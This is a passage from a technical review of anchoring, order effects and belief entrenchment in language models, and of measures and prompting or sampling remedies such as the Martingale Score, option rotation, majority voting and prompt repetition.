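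Long reasoning chains with many revisions can be a sign of error. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. The incorrect chains contained more revisions and more late bursts of backtracking. This correlation doesn't show that revisions cause errors, since hard problems can cause both.

### Whether longer reasoning removes anchoring

People often compare a long chain of thought to slow, deliberate thinking, which some psychologists believe can correct quick intuitive errors. If the comparison holds, anchoring should weaken as a model reasons longer. Kraishan (*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, 2026) tested this with 30 decision scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases, including anchoring.

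Each scenario had a control version and a version with the bias. Kraishan gave both to seven models from four families, ten times at each setting, and asked them to choose from a scale of 7 or 11 options. This took 12,350 calls. The bias score is

s = k × (mean choice with bias − mean choice in control) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. If an anchor moves the average choice from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.16.

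Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many the models actually used. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

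The requested limit did not reliably predict how much the models reasoned. Claude stayed far below the higher limits, GPT-5.1 used about the same number of tokens at all three positive limits, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest of these. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also reasoned when the limit was 0, so Kraishan excluded those 1,300 calls from the analysis and used related models without reasoning for comparison.

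The anchor shifted the average choice in the expected direction in all seven models. The mean score was 0.163 (95% interval 0.111 to 0.215), or about 1.6 options on an 11-point scale. Framing reliably shifted choices in the opposite direction from the one seen in people. Three other biases also tended to run opposite to the human pattern, but less reliably, and the sixth was absent.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. Across all six biases, the average size of the shift was 0.031 higher in the reasoning models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). No model's bias reliably fell as it used more tokens. One of two analyses of GPT-5.1 showed a slight rise, but this mostly reflects the difference between no reasoning and about 117 tokens of reasoning.

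The experiment is weaker evidence about anchoring than about the six biases together, because only five scenarios tested anchoring. Kraishan found no reliable trend for any single bias, but five scenarios could be too few to detect a moderate decline. The range of reasoning lengths was also narrow. GPT-5.1 wrote very little and Claude only a few hundred tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more but varied little between settings. The experiment did not test the much longer chains that models write for difficult mathematics.

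Kraishan treats the anchors as irrelevant, but if a model takes the number as a hint from the user, more reasoning gives the model no grounds to stop using it.

In the experiments described earlier, reasoning was associated with weaker anchoring in the tests by Huang and colleagues and a weaker primacy effect in those by Igoe and colleagues, but it did not help GPT-4.1 ignore earlier scores.

Token limits can also make reasoning look more helpful than it is. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open model was given a problem about getting to a car wash and often advised walking without settling how the car would get there. Reasoning seemed to reduce this error, which occurred in 45% to 95% of runs depending on the condition. But the 1,024-token limit had cut off many chains of reasoning before they reached an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the error rate was 85% to 100%, and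 the apparent benefit disappeared.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models. The average drop across scenarios was 0.015, but with so few scenarios the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). Kraishan contrasts this with the lack of any effect from longer reasoning. That contrast is too strong, because neither effect on anchoring was statistically reliable and the experiment didn't test the difference between them. Even if the effect is real, restating removes only about 9% of the anchoring, or 0.15 of an option on an 11-point scale.

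## How to measure dependence on order and on first opinions

To show that order or an early opinion changed an answer, researchers have to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

### A permutation test for order

A permutation test for order has four steps:

1. Choose a task in which the order of the items carries no information.
2. Write several versions of the prompt that differ only in that order.
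3. Run each version many times.
4. Compare the differences between orders with the differences between repeated runs of one order.

The first step can exclude many questions. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one collection of image puzzles because they referred to an image by its position. Rearranging the images changes what such a question means, so the correct answer should change too.

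Suppose a model has to say whether a driver ran a red light. It answers yes in 35 of 50 runs when Anna's statement comes first and in 25 of 50 when it comes last. The gap is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.10

A gap of two standard errors is borderline. A more exact test is to pool the 100 answers, split them randomly into two groups of 50, record the gap, and repeat this many times. If order has no effect, the real grouping is no different from a random one. About 6.6% of random groupings have a gap of at least 0.20 in either direction, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. With 200 runs per order and the same rates, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

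This test uses only one question, so repeating it can't support a claim about a model in general. That requires testing many different questions.

Free text has no yes rate to compare. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore turn each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. They measure how similar the replies to one prompt are to each other and to the replies to the other prompt. Then they shuffle the replies between the two groups B times and compute

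p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + B)

The test shuffles the replies rather than the similarity scores, because two scores that involve the same reply are not independent. It can miss any difference that the vectors don't capture, which might include a single changed digit in a long answer.

### Flips, noise and preferred positions

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes between orders. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli showed each question in six different orders to 18 models that read text and images, and counted a flip if any two of the six answers differed. The average flip rate was between 24% and 50%, depending on what they rearranged. The most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped on 13.4% of questions.

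A flip rate defined this way can be high even when order has no effect. If a model's answers don't depend on order but 5% of them are unusual, all six answers agree about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so the flip rate is about 26%. The researchers measured this noise for two Gemini models by running the same order six times at temperature 0 to remove deliberate randomness.

| Items rearranged | Model | Flips, different orders | Flips, same order |
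|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% |
| Medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 10% |
| Medical evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 11% |
| Medical evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 15% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, repeating the same order produced about 70% as many flips as changing it. The other 16 models had no such control at temperature 0. The Claude and GPT models ran with their default randomness because their interfaces reject the temperature setting. The open models always chose the most probable token. The ranking therefore partly reflects how random the models' answers were.

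Noise can also be small. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats political science studies that compare pairs of statements. Rerunning 493 requests unchanged gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. The system favoured the second statement in the first study but neither position in the other, so the flip rate alone does not show whether a system prefers one position.

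*Maya a1* (2026) measures flips and preferred positions separately in models that choose an option without writing text. It uses 270 questions, each with 12 options shown in 24 random orders. It subtracts each question's average accuracy so that hard questions don't distort the comparison, then compares the accuracy for each position of the correct option with 2,000 random shuffles. Laya flipped on 35.2% of questions, and its accuracy varied by 10.1 points between positions. Maya-v1 flipped on 10.7%, but its accuracy varied by only 1.4 points, no more than chance would produce.

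Counting how often a model chooses each letter is a better test for a preferred position than comparing accuracy before and after a shuffle. If the correct options are spread evenly over the positions both before and after, even a model that strongly prefers option A will gain about as many points as it loses. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers to law school admission questions when the options moved. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The paper attributes this to randomness, but a position preference could produce the same pattern. The paper also counted letter choices and reports non-significant results.

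With enough data, even a tiny preference becomes statistically significant. In one part of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude gave 29,580 answers to questions with five options in random order. It chose the first option 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The p-value is below 10⁻¹⁸, but the preference is only about two percentage points.

Question difficulty also affects whether a test can detect position bias, because a model that answers every question correctly picks the right option wherever it appears. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Finding no bias on easy questions is therefore only weak evidence that there is none on harder ones.

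### The Martingale Score

Order tests only work on prompts that researchers can rearrange. The steps in a chain of thought have to stay in sequence, so researchers need another method to test whether a model keeps its first opinion as it reasons.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a property of Bayes' rule: a reasoner who follows it expects new evidence to leave their estimate unchanged on average. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that the driver ran the light, and a new witness will say so with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The chance that you hear this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If you do, your probability rises to 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%, and otherwise it falls to 0.12 / 0.40 = 30%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which is where you started. If you expected to end up higher on average,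 you should already have raised your estimate.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. To test for it, He and colleagues collect many pairs of earlier and later opinions and fit a straight line to the changes:

change = β₀ + β₁ × earlier opinion + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive slope means that high opinions tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

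For example, suppose four opinions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The changes are −0.10, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.10, with an average of zero. To get the slope, we multiply each change by the distance of the earlier opinion from the average of 0.5, add the products and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

(0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35

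The experiments covered six models and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It was told to think critically, told to argue only for its existing belief, or given no special instruction. GPT-4o then assigned a probability to each step.

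The table gives the slope per step for chains of thought. An asterisk marks a slope that differs significantly from zero.

| Model | Forecasts, no instruction | Forecasts, critical | Forecasts, one-sided | Opinions, no instruction | Papers, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016* | 0.090* | 0.067* | 0.073* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021* | 0.012* | 0.045* | 0.050* | 0.068* |
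| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034* | 0.035* | 0.076* | 0.116* | 0.103* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | 0.007 | 0.034* | 0.121* | 0.101* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.013 | 0.074* | 0.142* | 0.089* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.028* | 0.052* | 0.104* | 0.082* |

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations that used a chain of thought. Most slopes were small. If opinions average 50% and don't drift overall, a slope of 0.10 moves an opinion from 80% to 83% in one step, although these shifts can add up over a long chain. In debates about forecasts, no slope differed significantly from zero.

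The instruction to argue only for the existing belief is a useful check because it should strongly entrench that belief. It did so for most models on forecasts, but on research papers it produced the only three negative slopes in the 54 combinations, including −0.149 for DeepSeek-V3. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for papers, which seems to be an average of absolute values. With the signs included, the average from their table is about 0.057.

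They also compare the score with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For chains of thought on forecasts, setups with a slope near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse. They found no such link for research papers. They describe the link for forecasts as causal, but it is a correlation across setups. The correlation also uses the absolute value of the slope, so it does not distinguish overreaction from entrenchment.

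### Other reasons for a slope

A positive slope can arise even if first statements have no influence on later ones, because the first statements may be too cautious. Suppose a model's calculations already support 90%, but it first states 80% and later states 90%. On another question, it moves from 20% to 10% for the same reason. If every first statement covers only a fraction c of the distance from 50% to the later one, the slope is 1/c − 1. With c = 0.8, the slope is 0.25.

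Outcomes can help separate the two explanations. If events the model first put at 80% happen 90% of the time, moving further from 50% improves the forecasts, but if they happen 70% of the time, it makes them worse. He and colleagues observed a small overall tendency for opinions to move toward the truth, which suggests that caution may explain part of the slope.

Errors in measuring the first opinion have the opposite effect. If the judge reads an opinion of 60% as 70% and reads the next one correctly, the opinion seems to fall by 10 points. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that random errors with variance σ² give a perfect Bayesian a slope of

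−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true opinions. If the true opinions have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors one of 0.05, the slope is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. That is as large as many of the positive slopes in the table, so random errors could hide real entrenchment.

To correct for this, Akke and colleagues use the opinion from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the two later readings. They divide the earlier opinion's covariance with the change by its covariance with the current opinion. In simulations of a perfect Bayesian, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

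The correction assumes that the judge's errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful in the experiments by He and colleagues. They show the judge, GPT-4o, all the steps at once and ask for its own assessment as an independent observer. The score may therefore partly measure how persuasive the text is to GPT-4o. Two human raters agreed well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each), but the text may have persuaded them too.

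With their corrected measure, Akke and colleagues found overreaction instead of entrenchment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and protein experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each round. The models' opinions about the best ingredients had negative slopes throughout and moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The chains in the other study contained mostly the model's own arguments and no new results, so both findings could be right. But overconfident first statements would also produce a negative slope, for the same reason that cautious ones produce a positive one.

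The same models kept proposing experiments close to those already in the prompt, even when their stated aim was to explore. Agents explored more when the researchers removed the list of past results and left them only a statistical tool trained on those results. Early material can therefore restrict what a model does even when its stated opinions change easily.

A slope of zero does not prove that a model reasons well. A model whose opinion never changes has a slope of zero, because all its changes are zero, and so does one whose opinion moves up or down at random. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the martingale property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the data carries no information, but the property is not a sufficient condition.

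### One experiment in 2,430 versions

All these measures depend on the prompts that researchers choose. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* reports 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, covering nine models and five questions. The anchoring indexes ranged from below 0 to above 1, while the typical range for people is 0.3 to 0.6.

A researcher could pick three models from different developers, all with an index near 0.5, and report that human-like anchoring holds across model families. Another could use the same data to report that anchoring does not occur. The study's author, Vaccaro, calls it an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

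The range exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Each set of answers appears twice, once with outliers and once without, and some of the most extreme of the 2,430 results will be extreme by chance. Still, a result from one prompt is weak evidence about a model, especially since a milder wording reversed Mistral's reaction to an earlier verdict on code. Testing several wordings and reporting the spread would be more informative.

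Vaccaro also recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their prompts, models and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro argues that this is useful even when a new experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes it easier to try many versions and publish only the one that worked.

### Resampling from a point in the reasoning

Unlike the methods above, resampling can show which sentence in a chain of thought determined the answer. Researchers cut the chain just before a sentence and let the model continue to a final answer many times, then repeat this with the cut just after the sentence. If 40 of 100 continuations from before the sentence reach answer A, and 85 of 100 from after it do, the sentence raised the probability of A by about 45 percentage points.

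When a sentence is removed from a chain of reasoning and the model continues from that point, it may write nearly the same sentence again, which makes the original look unimportant. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore uses a similarity score to separate replacements that repeat the original from those that differ in meaning. In a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, sentences that set up the problem came about a tenth of the way through the chain on average and had moderate to high importance. Sentences that checked earlier work came later and mattered less, and those that announced the final answer mattered least. Early sentences thus had considerable influence in this model, but it is hard to tell whether this was due to their position or their function, because problems are nearly always set up at the start.

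*Thought Branches* (2025) measures how persistently an idea returns after it is deleted. The researchers remove a sentence, generate new continuations, and look for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is close enough, they remove it too and repeat the process. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. An idea that keeps returning probably comes from the problem or the earlier reasoning, so deleting one sentence won't remove its influence.

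Sampling 100 continuations from each point in a 200-sentence chain requires about 20,000 continuations, and even then a sentence can easily look decisive by chance. If two answers are equally likely at every point, so no sentence matters, each measured difference still has a standard error of about 0.07, and the largest of the 200 will typically be around 0.2. Researchers should therefore retest the sentence they pick with new continuations.

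### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Necessary check |
|---|---|---|
| Does a number in the prompt shift an estimate? | Anchoring index | A prompt without the number |
| Does rearranging the items change the answer? | Permutation test or flip rate | Repeated runs of the same order |
| Does the model prefer a position? | Choices or accuracy by position | Many orders of each question |
| Do later opinions move further in the direction of the first? | Martingale Score | A correction for noise, and real outcomes |
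| What would the model answer if it stopped now? | Forced answering | More than one answer format |
| Which sentence changed the likely answer? | Resampling before and after it | New continuations for the chosen sentence |
| Does the result depend on the wording? | Many versions of the experiment | A list of versions fixed in advance |

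## Reducing the effect through prompts and sampling

The simplest remedies leave the model unchanged. Users can reword the prompt, run the model several times and combine the answers, or abandon unpromising runs early. These methods require anything from one extra sentence to thousands of extra runs. A method that cancels the influence of order may have no effect on anchoring.

### Telling the model to disregard an anchor

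Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several instructions on two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They took their questions from a game in which players predict real events, such as the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. Each prompt contained a useful fact (it was 68°F at the same time the previous Sunday). The anchored versions added another player's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F, which the researchers treat as an expert opinion. They ran each prompt 30 times.

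On the 12 questions with such predictions, Lou and Sun asked the models to reason step by step, to state general principles before reasoning, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on their reasoning and correct it. The table shows how much of the gap between the two predictions reappeared in the average answers. The figures are averages over the 12 questions, calculated from Lou and Sun's published differences.

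| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

No instruction clearly reduced the effect. Asking the models to ignore the prediction helped on one question, where it cut GPT-4o's gap from 575 to 268, but not on most of the others.

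Another player's prediction can be useful in a forecast, but following it is an error when the user has told the model to ignore it. The number is still in the prompt, where every later token can attend to it. A user who knows that a number is irrelevant can avoid the problem by deleting it. Rewriting a conversation, as described earlier, can similarly remove a model's own wrong assumptions. Warnings to judges and restating the anchor had weak or mixed results.

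Newer models respond to such instructions but can overcorrect. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* includes a test of hindsight in which models are told how a situation turned out and then estimate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. Telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 to set the outcome aside lowered its estimates by 3.9 percentage points. But with this instruction, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower probabilities than they had before being told the outcome. The wording of the question may explain part of this drop.

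### Anchors on both sides

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, GPT-4's answer without either prediction lay between the two, and it gave roughly the same answer with both in the prompt. For a temperature question with predictions of 60°F and 76°F, it answered 68°F without either and 68.5°F with both. On the other four questions, its answer with both stayed far from its answer without either, rising from 6 to 10 in one case.

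The method may have worked simply because the model averaged the two predictions. In the Ottawa example, its answer of 68 is exactly halfway between 60 and 76, but 68 is also the previous Sunday's temperature, so the model could have repeated that fact instead. If it averages, predictions of 60 and 100 would give 80. The method therefore needs anchors balanced around a good answer, and choosing them requires a rough idea of that answer. Lou and Sun also compared the results with the unanchored answers, not with the actual temperatures, so they did not show that accuracy improved.

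### Asking for several estimates at once

Another approach is to ask for five estimates in a single reply, each weighted by how likely it is, and take the weighted average. This adds only a few output tokens. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested it on 50 factual questions, with the random and reliable-source anchors described earlier. Each anchor was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knew the answer could reasonably ignore them all.

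For the random numbers, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.946 with a single estimate to 0.338 with five. Its estimates after the high anchor went from about 2.2 times those after the low anchor to about 1.3 times. In gpt-oss-120B, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197, and the difference between estimates after the high and low anchors grew from about 3% to about 17%. Both comparisons are descriptive averages, not confirmed effects. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 showed little anchoring with a single estimate, so the method had little to correct.

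The study also covered four other kinds of bias. Its author, Jhang, fixed 45 tests in advance. Eleven confirmed an effect in a particular direction, and not all of these compared one estimate with five. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for a meaningful difference, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120B was told that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, giving five estimates moved its answer about 10 points further from 100%.

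A follow-up experiment on probability problems measured the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the added error came from what the model wrote after the request, not from the weighted calculation.

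When a model writes five estimates in sequence, each one depends on those before it, so a poor first estimate can anchor the other four. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini, writing five unordered estimates raised the error from 10.9 to 19.3 points, while writing a single best estimate first and then five in ascending order lowered it to 7.3. The pilot used only four problems per condition, so it is weak evidence for any particular format.

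### Averaging over every order

Averaging can remove order dependence completely. The model answers the question once for each possible order of the n items, and the final probability of an answer y is

P̄(y) = (1/n!) × Σ P(y | π)

where the sum runs over all n! orders π. The order in which the user first lists the items makes no difference, because every starting order leads to the same set of prompts. But the cost rises very quickly. Three items need 6 passes through the model, five need 120 and ten need 3,628,800.

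Theorem 3 in *Bias by Necessity* describes this cost and a cheaper version that samples k random orders. Wu, Guo and Yiu show that the expected error of the sampled average is at most C/√k, where C is the standard deviation of the answer's probability across orders. C cannot exceed 0.5, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, 100 samples therefore bring the expected error down to 0.05, and 2,500 bring it down to 0.01. (The paper puts the second figure at about 10,000, but its own formula gives (0.5/0.01)², or 2,500.)

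The worst case is a model that is certain that an answer is right in half of the orders and wrong in the other half. If the standard deviation is 0.1, 100 samples are enough for an expected error of 0.01. Many applications need only the most likely option, so an error of 0.05 would not matter if the full average gave one option 80% and the other 20%. The theorem limits only the average error, so an individual result can be off by more.

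Wu, Guo and Yiu conclude that eliminating the bias is infeasible in practice, but the theorem supports this only for exact averaging over all orders. Other methods need far fewer passes.

### Rotating the options

Rotation uses only n orders of n items. For four options, these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each option appears once in every position. If each position adds a fixed bonus to the score of the option placed there, every option receives every bonus once, and the bonuses cancel.

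Suppose a model must choose between X and Y. It favours X by 0.4 in log-odds, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1. With X first, the log-odds for X are 1.4, a probability of 80%. With Y first, they are −0.6, or 35%, and the model picks Y. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives 0.4, or a probability of 60% for X, the same as without any bonus. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives about 58%.

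This problem now matters in practice because *DeciForm* (2026) and other recent systems that choose from a fixed list often make many small decisions in which the options have no natural order. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that rotation exactly cancels a bonus that adds to the log-probabilities. *BayesBench* (2026) has a similar proof for a bonus that adds to the probabilities. That assumption can't hold near the extremes, because adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.95 would give more than 1.

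Zhang and colleagues tested rotation on eleven open models and two tasks with 20 options each, sorting banking requests and sorting newsgroup posts. Before rotation, reversing the list changed 33% of the answers in each task. After averaging over all 20 rotations, reversal changed 14% of the answers for banking requests and 18% for newsgroup posts. Accuracy rose in all eleven models on both tasks, by an average of 7.2 and 5.9 points respectively. But on a separate benchmark of mixed decisions, rotation made no measurable difference to accuracy.

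If the position effect were a fixed bonus, no answers would have changed after rotation. Some did, and one likely reason is that rotation keeps most neighbouring options together. B comes right after A in three of the four rotations of ABCD, and the vectors for B can include information from A. With only two options, the two rotations cover every possible order, and order dependence fell from 18% to zero.

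*Bits or permutations?* found a similar partial improvement with four options in two small Qwen3 models. Answers still differed between rotations of the original list and rotations of the reversed list.

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four rotations | Flips, one order | Flips, four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 54.8% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.2% | 27.7% | 15.3% |

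One of its examples asks which items would be most useful at home in a power failure. A compressed version of the smaller model chose option A in all four rotations, so it picked the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, only once. Averaging each answer's probability over the rotations revealed a weaker preference for the correct answer that the bias toward A had hidden. The correct answer averaged 0.38, against 0.24 for the next highest.

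Rotation multiplies the number of passes by the number of options. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop once the leading option is far enough ahead of the next one. They use unlabelled examples to set the threshold so that the early decision would rarely differ from the one made after all rotations. In two of four tests, the procedure needed about 11 of 18 rotations and 9 of 20, respectively, with a verified disagreement rate below 1%. In the other two, it could not verify a rate that low.

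Repeating a judgment can improve it by reducing noise, so a fair test of rotation needs a control with the same number of runs in one order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) includes this control for models that grade texts by choosing a score from a list. It compares ten runs with the list of scores rotated, ten with it randomly ordered and ten with it always in the same order. Rotation and random ordering worked about equally well, and the benefit came from using different orders. With ten runs, it therefore seems to matter little whether each score appears in every position equally often.

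### Sorting the items first

A program can remove order dependence in a single pass by sorting the items before it builds the prompt. Alphabetical sorting gives the model "Anna, Ben, Carla" whether a user enters "Ben, Anna, Carla" or "Carla, Ben, Anna". According to *DeciForm*, every arrangement leads to the same internal sequence, and the program then maps the model's choice back to the user's list. The computation must also be deterministic, because a model that samples its answers could still vary from run to run.

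Sorting makes the answer consistent but does not remove the advantage of a position. If the model favours the first item, alphabetical sorting benefits Anna every time. In the example with X and Y, the model would always choose X, but renaming Y to "A" would make it always choose Y. A flip test would find no order dependence in either case.

A fixed order unrelated to names, such as sorting by a hash of each item's text, would stop items early in the alphabet from always getting the advantage, but one item in each list would still have it. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest sorting the items and then rotating them, which combines exact consistency with a more even spread of positions. Their argument rests on how the method is constructed, and they did not measure its effect on accuracy.

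### Repeating the prompt

Repeating the whole prompt addresses a different problem. If the answer options come before the question, the causal mask prevents their vectors from including information from the question, as described earlier. The second copy of the options comes after the first copy of the question, so it can attend to it.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) report tests of prompt repetition run in early 2025 on seven commercial models, including versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They told the models to answer without reasoning. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly lowered it in none. They used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results in 70 comparisons, divided between gains and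 losses.

The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. Adding full stops until the prompt was equally long did not help, so length alone can't explain the gains. The largest improvement was in finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. This task was designed to show the benefit, and the gains on ordinary tests were smaller.

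When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt produced five gains, one loss and 22 results without a significant difference. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that reasoning often begins by restating the prompt anyway. This restatement adds output tokens, which the model writes one by one, whereas it can process a repeated prompt all at once. Measured response times did not rise with repetition, except for Claude models with very long prompts. Repetition still doubles the input length, which can raise the price and may exceed the model's limit.

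Repeating only part of the prompt may be enough, though not every part helps. Ok and Lee recovered more than half of the lost accuracy by repeating the options, but Leviathan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeating only the question brought no gain. *PARTREP* (2026) uses a small trained component to choose important tokens and adds them after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens:". In one comparison, this raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.4%. Two other settings of the component gave 80.1% and 80.6%, so much of that small gain depends on the setting.

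A third copy helps less consistently. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* cites several studies in which additional copies did not help with tasks about a text as a whole. In experiments by Leviathan and colleagues, models were often much better at finding items in a list with three copies than with two.

Repeating the prompt is unlikely to eliminate anchoring because it repeats the anchor too, and the second copy of the question can attend to both copies of the anchor. Leviathan and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary questions and did not measure the influence of irrelevant numbers.

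### Independent answers and a vote

When the early framing comes from the model's own words, a fresh run may begin differently. Researchers therefore let the model answer the same question K times and choose the most common final answer:

q = mode(q₁, …, qₖ)

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples K chains of thought for the same problem and picks the most common final answer, even if it falls short of a majority. This uses roughly K times as many output tokens as a single chain. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 53% of problems from three mathematics tests with a single chain and 67% with a vote over 32 chains.

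Voting works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. In the earlier example of the crashing program, chance words led about 60% of replies to blame a full disk and 40% to blame a memory leak. If the leak is the true cause, a single reply is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 replies about 15%, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. Voting removes the influence of a chance opening, but it makes the more common answer almost certain to win, even when that answer is wrong.

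The split between the votes can still be useful because it shows the model's uncertainty, which a single confident reply would hide. The user might learn, for example, that 60% of replies gave the disk as the cause and 40% gave memory.

The same problem arises when most samples begin with the same wrong approach. Suppose 70% of the chains start this way and all reach the same wrong answer, while the other 30% reach the right one. The wrong answer wins the vote however many chains the model writes. If the 70% were instead spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each would get 7%, and the right answer would win with 30%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* raises a related concern that reasoning models' errors may be too consistent for a vote to correct.

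Voting is even less useful against an anchor in the prompt, because every sample contains it. On two of Lou and Sun's questions, both GPT models' average answers after seeing each of the two predictions differed by exactly as much as the predictions did. The models therefore seem to have repeated the prediction in all 30 runs, so a vote would return the same number. Countering a framing in the prompt requires varying the prompt between runs, for example by changing the order of its contents or using opposing anchors.

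### Dropping weak openings early

If a poor opening makes failure more likely, finishing every chain wastes computation. Liao and colleagues had reasoning models write 64 openings of 512 tokens for each question. A reward model, a separate network trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning, scored each opening. The reasoning model then completed only the best 16, and a vote among their answers determined the final one.

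| Model | Accuracy, all 64 chains | Accuracy, best 16 openings | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 41.2% | 41.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 70.2% | 70.1% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6% | 57.9% | 29% |

The figures are averages over three mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond. The last column gives the tokens used relative to all 64 chains. Accuracy stayed about the same while the models wrote roughly 70% fewer tokens. Each competition had only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

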